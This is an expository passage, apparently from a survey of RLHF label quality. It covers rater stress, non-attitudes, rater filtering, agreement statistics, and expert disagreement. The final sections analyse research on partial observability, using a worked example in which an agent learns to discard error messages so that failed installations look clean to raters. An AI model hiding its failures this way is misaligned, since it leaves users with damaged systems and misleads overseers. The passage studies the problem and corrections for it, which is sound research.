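A rater's judgement might also change over a shift or a difficult month. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or distressing material could change which answers people prefer. The same person would then choose differently under different conditions, which is separate from the familiar differences in judgement between people with different backgrounds.

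They express this by letting the reward for an answer depend on the rater's state. The share of votes for an answer is then an average over the states that raters are in:

P(A preferred to B) = the average over states s of σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

Suppose a user describes a painful break-up. Answer A offers measured advice, and answer B begins with strong emotional reassurance. Rested raters give A a reward 1 higher than B, so 73 in 100 choose A. Strained raters give B a reward 1 higher than A, so only 27 in 100 choose A. If 30% of labels come from strained raters, A gets about 59% of the vote and the difference in reward shrinks to 0.37. If more than half of the labels come from strained raters, B gets most of the votes.

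This shift is systematic, so collecting more labels would not correct it, even if each rater's stress had a separate cause. If a shared deadline strains many raters at once, their labels also become less independent, so a thousand labels provide less information than they normally would.

The argument is mathematically sound, but nobody has yet shown that stress affects preference labels in this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis with five predictions, a protocol for auditing models and a plan for a pilot study, but report no measured effect. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with less from preference ranking. Strain might carry over to preference ranking if the same workers do both kinds of work.

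Sawyer's panic attacks are evidence of strain, but not of a change in her preferences. Public datasets can't show whether strain changes raters' preferences either, because they usually lack records of workload, breaks and what the rater had seen earlier. A developer could test this by showing raters the same pairs at the start and end of a shift.

### Answers without opinions

All of these errors can occur only if the rater has a preference for the label to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters sometimes have no preference. They draw on six decades of research into surveys and decision-making.

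In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found very low correlations on several issues. Many respondents seemed to answer without having a stable opinion. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and responses change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. A rating scale with no tie also forces raters to express a preference they may not have. More time or knowledge may not give them one, as with the two equally charming birthday poems.

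A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. It contains some information about the person but depends heavily on how the question is asked. People respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. They may also choose A over B but give B the higher score. Asking raters to score answers from 1 to 7 could therefore produce a different winner from asking them which answer is better.

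Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets of ratings out of 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chat models' answers, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases, or 20%. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

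Of 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same, 25 were classified as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Most of the others looked like carelessness or confusion about the task. The non-attitudes are 57% of these inconsistent cases, not of all preference labels. The classification relied on judgement. For example, an unstable rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. But PRISM's raters saw answers from several models together, and someone might reasonably give a greeting a lower score when a friendlier one appears beside it.

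PluriHarms, the other dataset, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across all seven prompt pairs, 36% of the paired ratings differed by at least 15 points, but four of the pairs differed in meaning, so one prompt should have scored higher than the other. The other three pairs differed only in wording, which makes them a better test of how much wording affects ratings. On these, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

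Raters can also be consistent but apply different criteria. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency test, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values even though it came from reading the instructions differently. Clarifying the instructions would be a better remedy than removing either rater.

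### What filtering removes

An obvious remedy is to discard inconsistent raters' labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters judged the prompts more harmful on average.

In their abstract, they also attribute a shift of over 13 points in mean ratings to filtering. In the analysis, however, 13.19 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves of raters. If both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by half as much, or about 6.6 points. That is still a large change for a cleaning step that developers might regard as routine.

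The less consistent raters were also more lenient, so their inconsistency was not random error around a shared average. Inattention may explain some of it, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation. Filtering out inconsistent raters would therefore be unlikely to exclude one obvious social group, but it would disproportionately exclude people who found the prompts less harmful.

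Consistency doesn't show whether those people were mistaken. A rater who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and as severe as the scale allows, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary. This could explain part of the link between consistency and severity.

Changing guidelines create a similar problem. A conscientious contractor who scored an answer 6 under last month's guidelines and 3 under this month's would look less reliable than a colleague who had ignored the update.

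Where a gold label exists, a developer can check whether the discarded raters were wrong more often, for example by running tests on code. PluriHarms has no gold labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model trained on the remaining labels. For most cases, they suggest giving uncertain labels less weight, improving the question, and excluding responses only when there is good evidence that they contain no preference. Repeating even a few items would provide some of that evidence.

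How to treat inconsistent raters also depends on their role. A developer that uses raters to extend its own judgement can reasonably drop those who apply the rules erratically. But if raters represent the public, dropping the inconsistent ones denies them a say in the decision, much like discarding the ballots of voters who changed their minds. It would be fairer to ask them again with a clearer question and the option to say they have no preference.

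## How often raters agree with better-informed judges

Researchers measure how common these errors are by comparing raters' choices with a known answer or with the choices of someone better placed to judge. They usually report an *agreement rate*, the share of comparisons on which two judges choose the same output. For preference labels, this rate is mostly between 60% and 80%, while random choice would give 50%. These figures are easy to misread because the raters may have been compared with an answer key, an expert or another rater with the same weaknesses.

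### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers, with one correct answer in each pair, and agree on 73 pairs. On each of the other 27, exactly one rater is right, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 13.5%, if they are wrong whenever they agree, to 86.5%, if they are right whenever they agree.

Narrowing this range takes an assumption about how their errors are related. The simplest is that each rater is right with probability p on every pair and that their errors are independent. They then agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)²:

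agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 73% is consistent with a p of about either 0.84 or 0.16, since two raters who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right.

In the earlier Python example, 73 raters in 100 chose the broken function. Two raters picked at random would both choose it with probability 0.73² and both choose the working one with probability 0.27², so they would agree about 61% of the time. A developer who saw only that 61%, and assumed that raters are right more than half the time, would put their accuracy at 73% when it is actually 27%.

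Most datasets will contain both easy pairs and misleading ones, where the faulty answer looks better. If 70% of pairs are easy and 30% are misleading, raters might be right 84% of the time on the easy pairs but only 16% of the time on the misleading ones. They would still agree with each other 73% of the time, because they agree equally often on both kinds of pair, but their overall accuracy would fall to 64%.

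Shared instructions can have the same effect as a shared bias. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting their coders to agree, and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

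### Cohen's kappa

Some agreement is luck, and how much depends on how often raters use each label. If two raters each mark 90% of answers as safe, they will agree on 82% even if they choose the answers at random (81% that both call safe and 1% that both call unsafe). An agreement rate of 85% would then be unimpressive. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

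In the safety example, κ is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. When raters choose between two answers shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a κ of 0.46.

Kraus and Kroll recommend agreement measures that correct for chance over raw percentages. Cohen's kappa is for two raters. With more raters, they recommend Fleiss' kappa if everyone judges every item and Krippendorff's alpha if not.

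Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used kappa to measure agreement in real preference data. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course, gave them an hour of training, and had two of them judge each of 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. Annotators could choose either answer or neither. The two annotators gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs and chose opposite answers on 19%, and on the rest one of them had no preference.

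With three options, chance agreement is only about 36%, so the 59% is better than it looks next to the 73% above. Dsouza and Kovatchev report a weighted κ of 0.40, which counts opposite choices as a bigger disagreement than a choice against no preference. With two options, 70% agreement would give the same κ.

Kappa doesn't correct for shared bias. If two raters both like long answers, they will agree more often than chance predicts, and their kappa will rise.

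### Labellers, researchers and crowds

The best-known early figures come from OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation (Stiennon et al.), whose dataset contains nearly 65,000 human comparisons. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that annotators agreed 72% of the time across the whole dataset. Replacing one annotator's choice with the most common choice of three raised this to 77%.

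The project's researchers were better placed than hired labellers to know what the project wanted, but they agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries sampled from the same trained model. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, which were between a model's summary and one written by a person.

When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise probably came from researchers pointing out things their colleagues had missed, which is what idealised feedback is supposed to achieve. But people also defer to confident colleagues, so 95% is an upper estimate of how far discussion settled the question.

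Two pairs from the dataset show how much agreement depends on the summaries being compared. In one, 22 annotators compared two summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States. Both summaries were clear, and the annotators split 11 to 11. The other pair summarised a post by someone dating a married man who still lived with his wife. One summary said plainly that none of the writer's friends supported them, while the other said "This is not what friends see when they look at me." All 22 annotators chose the clear one.

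A developer could therefore raise the agreement rate by pairing good answers with bad ones, without improving the raters. Comparing agreement rates from studies that used different pairs is risky for the same reason.

In Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant, by Bai and colleagues in 2022, average agreement between the company's researchers and its crowd workers was poor, according to Gooding and Mansoor. The researchers also found that a worker's agreement with them did not reliably indicate the overall quality of the conversations. If so, a developer who kept only the workers who agreed with the researchers might lose some good ones.

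Crowd workers did worse when rating the quality of summaries. Gooding and Mansoor cite two studies, from 2010 and 2021, that advised against using crowd workers for this because their ratings did not correlate with experts' ratings. The later study's criteria were coherence, factual consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. A mismatch on factual consistency is more worrying than one on how well a summary reads, because consistency can be checked against the source.

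However, some of the mismatch may come from people reading the criteria differently. A review of annotation guidelines found more than 200 variations in the terms researchers used for aspects of quality. Gooding and Mansoor add that even experts need to meet and resolve their differences before their ratings become reliable.

### Finding planted errors

An answer key avoids relying on fallible experts. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, made one by planting errors. They had GPT-4o mini write two answers of five or eight sentences to each of 100 factual questions. They then changed one to three facts, such as names, numbers or dates, in one answer and corrected any obvious mistakes they noticed in the other. The gold label was the answer without planted errors.

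One question is about the architecture of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. In the faulty answer, the tower has nine storeys and began to lean because of its unstable foundation "and possibly sabotage". The better answer gives it eight storeys. A careful reader will notice that the numbers differ, but won't know which is right without looking it up.

Three non-expert annotators judged every pair. On average, they called 18% of the pairs ties, and when they chose an answer, they matched the gold label 76.8% of the time. Out of 100 judgements, that makes about 63 right, 19 wrong and 18 ties. If the 19 wrong choices were unlucky guesses, about as many of the right ones were lucky guesses, so annotators would have identified the faulty answer without guessing in only about 44 cases.

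The two answers in each pair came from the same model and differed little in length, tone or layout, so comparing them is a fairly good test of whether people notice factual errors. The annotators' mistakes are also probably more random than usual, because in everyday preference data a wrong answer may also be longer or more confident.

Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue may have lowered their annotators' accuracy. AI judges that could search the web did slightly better, at around 80%. The gold labels aren't perfect either. GPT-4o mini may have made unnoticed mistakes, so the answer without planted errors is only likely to be the more accurate one. But those mistakes could hardly explain all 19 wrong choices, since the researchers know that every answer the gold labels reject contains at least one error.

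### When experts are the standard

Where there is no answer key, the value of experts' judgements as a gold label depends partly on how far the experts agree.

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience (median 10). Eleven lawyers from two large American firms volunteered through their firms' pro bono programmes, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. They judged work on 30 realistic tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour or drafting questions for potential jurors.

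Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the work. For each task, the researchers told it to write versions that were excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision, completeness and depth of analysis. The lawyers preferred the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When comparing versions from two different quality levels, a lawyer agreed with the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 61.8% to 70.7%).

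The 66.2% figure isn't directly comparable with the 72% for summaries, because a majority verdict varies less than a single person's judgement. About 17 lawyers judged each combination of task and quality levels. If we treat the majority as a fixed verdict that each lawyer independently matches 66% of the time, two individual lawyers would agree on about 55% of pairs, or somewhat more if some pairs were easier than others.

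Some of the disagreement will reflect differences between the outputs the lawyers saw. Yang and colleagues had generated 50 versions for each task and quality level, and the lawyers usually saw different ones. The researchers also made the comparisons hard on purpose, by choosing a way of creating differences in quality on which an AI judge picked the intended winner less than 70% of the time. It had done so up to 90% of the time on other methods they tried. The result therefore doesn't mean that lawyers can barely tell good legal work from bad.

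The lawyers were encouraged to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgement, but the median comparison took 1.92 minutes, about as long as the hurried raters in earlier examples had. A study that describes its gold labels as the work of experts with ample time should also report how long those experts took.

More time didn't obviously help. For half of their tasks, the lawyers scored outputs against a detailed rubric instead of comparing them. Scoring took a median of 4.73 minutes. Yang and colleagues pooled the judgements for each task and checked how well the pooled results matched the intended order of excellent, good and intermediate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the comparisons averaged 0.91 and the rubrics 0.15.

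The high score for comparisons shows how pooling reduces random error, since individual choices matched the intended order only two times in three. But a systematic preference for longer outputs could also have raised the score, because the better outputs were usually longer. To test this, Yang and colleagues regenerated some of the weaker outputs to reverse the difference in length, and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that length accounted for about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference for the better output beyond chance. This assumes that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it.

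Yang and colleagues avoid calling this a bias, because thorough legal work often needs more words. But if lawyers do reward length for its own sake, as visitors to Arena may, a crowd worker who does the same will agree with them more often without judging the law any better. Agreement with experts would then overstate the crowd worker's accuracy.

The rubrics' poor score is weaker evidence against rubrics than it seems. The intended order came from instructions to a model, while lawyers wrote the rubrics with specific legal tasks in mind. About three quarters of comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the rubrics may have measured things that the instructions hardly changed.

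### Experts who change their minds

If an expert's verdict changes from one occasion to the next, no rater can match it reliably. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, who had scored business proposals generated from patents. The criteria included technical validity, market size and innovativeness. About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point.

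A shift of one point is small, and two proposals could both shift without changing which one ranks higher. The sample may also have been as small as eight scores, since all three percentages are multiples of one eighth. The result is a good reason to ask experts to repeat some of their judgements, but not a reliable estimate of how often they change their minds.

Dsouza and Kovatchev have firmer evidence of inconsistency, though their annotators were students. The annotators compared pairs of answers and, at a different time, scored each answer from 1 to 5. An annotator's scores implied the same preference as their direct comparison in only 60% of cases, barely more than the 59% on which two different annotators agreed. The κ was somewhat higher within annotators (0.50) than between them (0.40). Few pairs were ambiguous in both formats, so unclear pairs usually didn't fully explain the inconsistency.

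Lin and colleagues had experts write down their criteria, which might stabilise their judgements, and used the answers to adjust a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert's scores. Adding the criteria to a description of the expert's background made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts, better for one and no different for the other.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't easily put into words. This is plausible, but the experts wrote down their criteria after they had scored the proposals, so they may have been rationalising. The small model may also have made poor use of the extra text, and a person might learn much more from the same criteria.

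Some disagreement between experts is legitimate. An investor and an engineer may rate a proposal differently because the investor cares more about its market and the engineer cares more about whether it can be built. Averaging their scores would produce a verdict that neither holds. In such cases, Lin and colleagues recommend modelling a range of expert opinion instead of training a model to imitate one supposedly correct expert.

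### How many raters an item needs

Developers usually collect between one and five ratings per item. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology tested whether this is enough for comparing two models. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) compare the choice between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item to reviewing a restaurant, where 1,000 people could try one meal each or 20 people could try the same 50 meals. Both require 1,000 meals, but the second gives more information about each dish.

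In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice. They first estimated how opinions tend to split, using real datasets of toxic comments, unsafe chatbot conversations, offensive language and tweets about jobs in which several people had rated each item. They then generated ratings for two imaginary models. Model A's ratings followed the same split as the human ratings, while model B's included some noise, so A was better by design. They varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item to see when a statistical test could detect that A was better.

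The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended on the measure. For a measure that uses only the majority vote, Korn and Welty advise spending the budget on more items. Such a measure treats a comment that 51% of people call toxic the same as one that 90% call toxic. A measure that compares the whole split of opinion needs more raters per item, often more than ten. For every dataset, at least one measure gave a reliable result with no more than 1,000 ratings in total.

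These simulations treated ratings of different items as unrelated. But one person rates many items, and someone who is strict about one comment will probably be strict about others. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of raters across items. On one measure of the split of opinion, the number of raters needed per chatbot conversation rose from 40 to 100, while the budget stayed at 1,000 ratings. For toxic comments, the number rose from 9 to 20 and the budget doubled from 500 to 1,000. When they used the majority vote to measure accuracy on toxic comments, one rater per comment was still the best choice, but the budget rose from 500 ratings to 2,500.

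Other work gives apparently conflicting advice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) recommends as many as 100 ratings per item in some cases. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating a set of documents once gives more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. Different purposes probably explain much of the conflict. A developer needs to see systems on many documents to rank them, but needs many people to read the same document to learn how much they disagree about it.

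None of the simulations used preference labels, so the exact numbers may not apply to RLHF. The simulations also took human ratings as the standard, and even a large crowd may be wrong.

If each rater is independently right 73% of the time, a majority of three is right 82% of the time and a majority of eleven 95% of the time. But in the Python example each rater picks the working function only 27% of the time, so under the same assumption, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. A majority of three picks the working function 18% of the time, and a majority of eleven 5% of the time.

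### When ordinary labels are good enough

Kraus and Kroll place rating tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. Tasks at the objective end have one correct answer that anyone can observe, such as how many times a name appears in a document. Instructions can define the tasks in the middle well, but raters can still reasonably disagree, for instance about what a blurred photograph shows. At the subjective end, raters have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, for instance to decide whether a remark is sexist.

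The scale helps with interpreting disagreement. If two people get different counts of how often a name appears, at least one of them has made a mistake, which the developer should correct. But when they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, the disagreement may be what the developer needs to know. The scale doesn't show how well an ordinary rater will do, because a question can have one correct answer that the rater has no way of knowing, such as the number of storeys in the Tower of Pisa, which is as objective as a word count.

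Ordinary labels should be a good substitute for informed ones when the rater can see everything that matters and the difference between the answers is large. Examples include the garbled summary that lost 22 to 0, an answer in the wrong language, and an answer that lists four items when the user asked for five. Experts have little to add in these cases, and a few raters are enough to catch the occasional careless click.

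Ordinary labels are much less reliable when raters can't see the decisive fact. The annotators who judged the planted errors did better than chance, but they chose wrongly or called a tie in more than a third of cases, even without misleading differences in style. Judgements of programs have the same problem, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who worked under a time limit, often approved incorrect ones. A developer should spend money on giving these raters evidence before hiring more of them, because extra votes help only if most raters already tend to choose correctly.

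For tasks such as judging whether a business idea is innovative, there may be no single informed judgement to match. An agreement rate of 65% with one expert could then be as high as anyone should expect, given how often experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements. Comparing how opinions are split among raters and among experts would be more useful. If 60% of experts prefer an answer and 90% of raters do, the raters may be responding to something that the experts discount.

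Many requests involve both matters of fact and matters of opinion. A legal memo that misquotes a contract is wrong whatever anyone prefers, but good lawyers differ on whether to take a cautious or an aggressive line. A single preference label covers both, so a rater who likes the aggressive memo may choose it even if it misquotes the contract. Checking the quotations first, and asking raters to choose only between memos that pass, would prevent this.

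## When raters do not see everything: inferring preferences from mistaken beliefs

Many chat models now browse websites, edit files and run commands before they report back. A rater who judges this work often sees only part of it, such as a log or a final message, and has to guess the rest. The rater's label can therefore be wrong even if the rater wants the right things. But a developer who knew what the rater had guessed might be able to work out what the rater would have preferred had they seen everything.

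Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of this problem and of when the correction works.

### A silent log

Suppose a user asks an agent to install some software. The installation works half the time. Success is worth 4 to the user, and failure is worth −5 because it leaves the computer in a mess. Doing nothing is worth 0.

The agent can install the software normally, in which case the log records either a success or an error. It can also add a short instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log, just as if the agent had done nothing.

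The rater sees only the log. When it is empty, they think there is an 80% chance that the agent did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. They therefore value an empty log at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

| What the agent does | True value | How good it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −1 |
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−5) = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−5) = −0.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5 |

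The agent should do nothing, but training on this rater's labels will teach it to install the software and hide the errors.

Making the rater more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. If the rater thinks silence hides a failure with probability q, doing nothing looks worth −5q and hiding errors looks worth 2 − 2.5q, which is higher for every q from 0 to 1. Hiding errors looks better because it still shows a success half the time, whereas doing nothing always leaves a suspicious silence. In their own version of the example, Lang and colleagues likewise find that when an installation has some chance of working but too little to be worth attempting, standard RLHF never selects the agent that leaves it alone.

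### What standard RLHF maximises

In the general model, s is everything that happens while the agent works, and the return G(s) is the total reward for it. The rater sees only an observation o, such as the log. Their *belief model*, B(s | o), gives the probability they assign to each possible s after seeing o. They value the observation at its expected return:

V(o) = the sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s)

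The rater then chooses between two observations according to the Bradley–Terry model, with V in place of the reward. The model multiplies the difference in V by a number β, which measures how reliably the rater picks the observation they value more.

Standard RLHF ignores B and treats the rater's judgement of what they think happened as a judgement of what actually happened. A hidden failure therefore gets the value the rater gave to silence. Lang and colleagues write J(π) for the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) for the average value the rater places on what they see of its behaviour. The developer wants to maximise J, but with enough labels standard RLHF maximises J_obs. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

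The two quantities differ because the rater misjudges some outcomes. An outcome's *overestimation error* is how much better it looks to the rater than it is, and its *underestimation error* is how much worse it looks. Either error is zero if the rater doesn't misjudge the outcome in that direction. In the example, a hidden failure is worth −5 but looks worth −1, so its overestimation error is 4. The policy of hiding errors produces a hidden failure half the time, so its average overestimation error is 2. Doing nothing has an underestimation error of 1.

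Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference policy, which here is the best policy by J:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher J_obs.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower J.

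Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Overjustification is a fault even though it leaves the rater with a less pessimistic picture. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest discussing what to do next, but instead uses the whole hour to prove how much work was done. The adviser ends up better informed about last week, but they miss the more useful discussion.

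Their main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. Under that assumption, a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is best by J but not by J_obs.

For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that standard RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation error, less underestimation error, or both.

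In the example, hiding errors counts as both. It raises overestimation from 0 to 2, and it lowers underestimation from 1 to 0 because the agent no longer does the one thing the rater undervalues. The second label is technically correct but seems a poor description of an agent that hides its failures.

A change to the example produces overjustification without deception. Suppose the user hates concealment, so that a hidden failure is worth −10, and the rater is 60% sure that silence means one. Silence, and so doing nothing, now looks worth −6. Hiding errors looks worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1, and installing openly looks worth −0.5. RLHF will select the agent that installs openly, which takes a bad gamble with the user's computer because doing nothing would have looked suspicious.

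The theorem doesn't imply that a limited view always causes harm, since the best policy may also be the one that looks best. It also doesn't quantify the harm. It assumes a simplified rater who calculates expected values and makes only random errors in choosing. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect real raters to do at least as badly.

Two other assumptions matter more for chat models. The first is that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world, which leaves out agents that describe their own work and may do so falsely. The second is that the rater's belief stays fixed during training. Once the agent in the example always installs and hides errors, every silent log conceals a failure, but the rater still puts the chance of failure at 20%. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly which policy had produced a log would make no error on average, and J_obs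 would equal J. Telling raters how an agent tends to behave could therefore improve their labels even if they see no more of its work.

### Correcting for a known belief

Suppose the developer knows that the rater believes silence means an 80% chance that nothing happened and a 20% chance of a hidden failure. The Bradley–Terry model turns the rater's labels into differences in value. With β equal to 1, a success is worth 9 points more to the rater than a visible error, and silence is worth 4 points more than a visible error.

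Let N be the value of doing nothing and F the value of a failure, and assume for now that a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one. Silence is worth 0.8N + 0.2F to the rater, which is 0.8(N − F) more than a visible error. Since this difference is 4, N − F is 5, so doing nothing is 5 points better than failing. Trying to install is on average only 4.5 points better than failing, because it succeeds half the time and a success is 9 points better than a failure. So the agent should do nothing. The developer has recovered the informed preference from labels that, taken at face value, ranked doing nothing last.

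This calculation assumes that hidden and visible failures are equally bad. Without that assumption, the developer can infer from the labels only that 0.8N + 0.2H = −1, where H is the value of a hidden failure. The true values, N = 0 and H = −5, satisfy this equation, but so do N = −2 and H = 3. The second solution would mean that the user enjoys failures as long as the agent conceals them, and that the agent should install and hide errors. Both solutions predict exactly the same labels, so collecting more labels would not help the developer tell which is correct.

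Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*. The table **B** lists the rater's beliefs, with one row for each observation. A change to the returns leaves every label the same if it averages to zero under every row. In the example, lowering N by 2 and raising H by 8 does this, because 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 8 = 0. To be part of the ambiguity, the change must also be possible to produce by changing the rewards of the states the agent passes through, since a return is the sum of these rewards. The ambiguity is therefore ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **Γ** converts rewards into returns. If it contains only zero, labels that exactly follow the model determine the returns up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

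The second condition can remove ambiguity left by the beliefs alone. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs the Python package NumPy. A successful installation produces no message, so the rater can't tell it from a decision to skip the package. But the same states occur in other sequences that the rater can identify, and the values of those states resolve the ambiguity. In another example, the agent installs CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. The labels determine only an average of the two cases, so even a developer with the correct belief model might infer that the user likes having errors hidden.

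A developer will never know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the belief model cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns:

size of the error in G ≤ ρ × (size of G) × C

Here ρ is the size of the error in the belief model, and C depends on how clearly the rater's beliefs distinguish the possible outcomes.

Two variations on the example, again with hidden and visible failures equally bad, show the limits of the guarantee. In the first, the developer thinks the rater's suspicion is 10% when it is really 20%, and so calculates N − F as 4 / 0.9, or about 4.44. The error is modest, but the estimate is below the 4.5 for trying to install, so the developer will train the agent to do the wrong thing. In the second, the rater is 98% sure that silence hides a failure, so their labels contain very little information about the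 value of doing nothing. If the developer puts the suspicion at 99%, they will calculate N − F as 10 instead of 5. C is very large in cases like this, and the guarantee is of little practical use.

Lang and colleagues also tested the correction with a simulated rater in their CUDA and NumPy examples. For each of four combinations of success rate and belief, they fitted one reward model in the standard way and another that took the rater's beliefs into account, then calculated the best policy for each model. The standard method led to a suboptimal policy in all four cases, while the corrected method found the best policy in three. Ambiguity explains the corrected method's one failure. It was also present in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

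The algorithm in this experiment received the simulated rater's exact beliefs and choice probabilities. The results confirm that the mathematics works on small problems, but they do not provide evidence that anyone can write down the beliefs of a real person reading a log with thousands of lines.

### Describing beliefs through features

People might think that some code "works, but looks messy", but they don't assign a probability to every possible history of the computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes a belief as a list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each is present. The rater's score for an output is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much the rater likes or dislikes the feature. The true value uses the same weights but the features' actual strengths.

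One of their examples is code with security vulnerabilities. If a rater notices none of the vulnerabilities in the code they see, their scores contain no information about how much they would mind one. The same scores could come from a rater who hates vulnerabilities or from one who likes them.

A developer can solve this by adding one piece of code in which the rater does notice the vulnerability. Suppose the rater scores it −7, and scores another piece 3 that has the same other features but a vulnerability they missed. If the developer knows what the rater noticed in each piece, they can infer that the rater values a vulnerability at −10. They can then correct the second score to −7 without asking the rater to look at the code again.

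Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. A model is complete if every combination of features that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater has believed they were seeing. The rater can therefore be wrong about many outputs, as long as their beliefs across all the outputs are varied enough and the developer knows what those beliefs were.

The developer doesn't need to know the rater's own features either. A second belief model *covers* the rater's true one if it can reproduce every combination of real values and ratings that the true one can. For example, a rater may judge code by whether it is "sloppy", while the developer's model has separate features for missing tests and unclear names. If sloppiness is a fixed weighted sum of the two, both in the code and in the rater's beliefs about it, the developer's model covers the rater's. Lang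 and Forré prove that a complete model that covers the true one recovers the correct values.

These two requirements conflict. Adding features makes a model more likely to cover the rater's, but each one is another quantity the ratings must determine. A covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

Assumptions about the rater's values can reduce the ambiguity again. Lang and Forré imagine a robot hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid, while the rater watches from below and can't tell a scene from its mirror image. If the two scenes can have different rewards, a reward for pressing the button in one could cancel a penalty for pressing it in the other without changing the ratings. The developer can remove this ambiguity by assuming that mirror images are equally good. That assumption is safe for a button, but assumptions about what people want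 from medical advice would be harder to defend.

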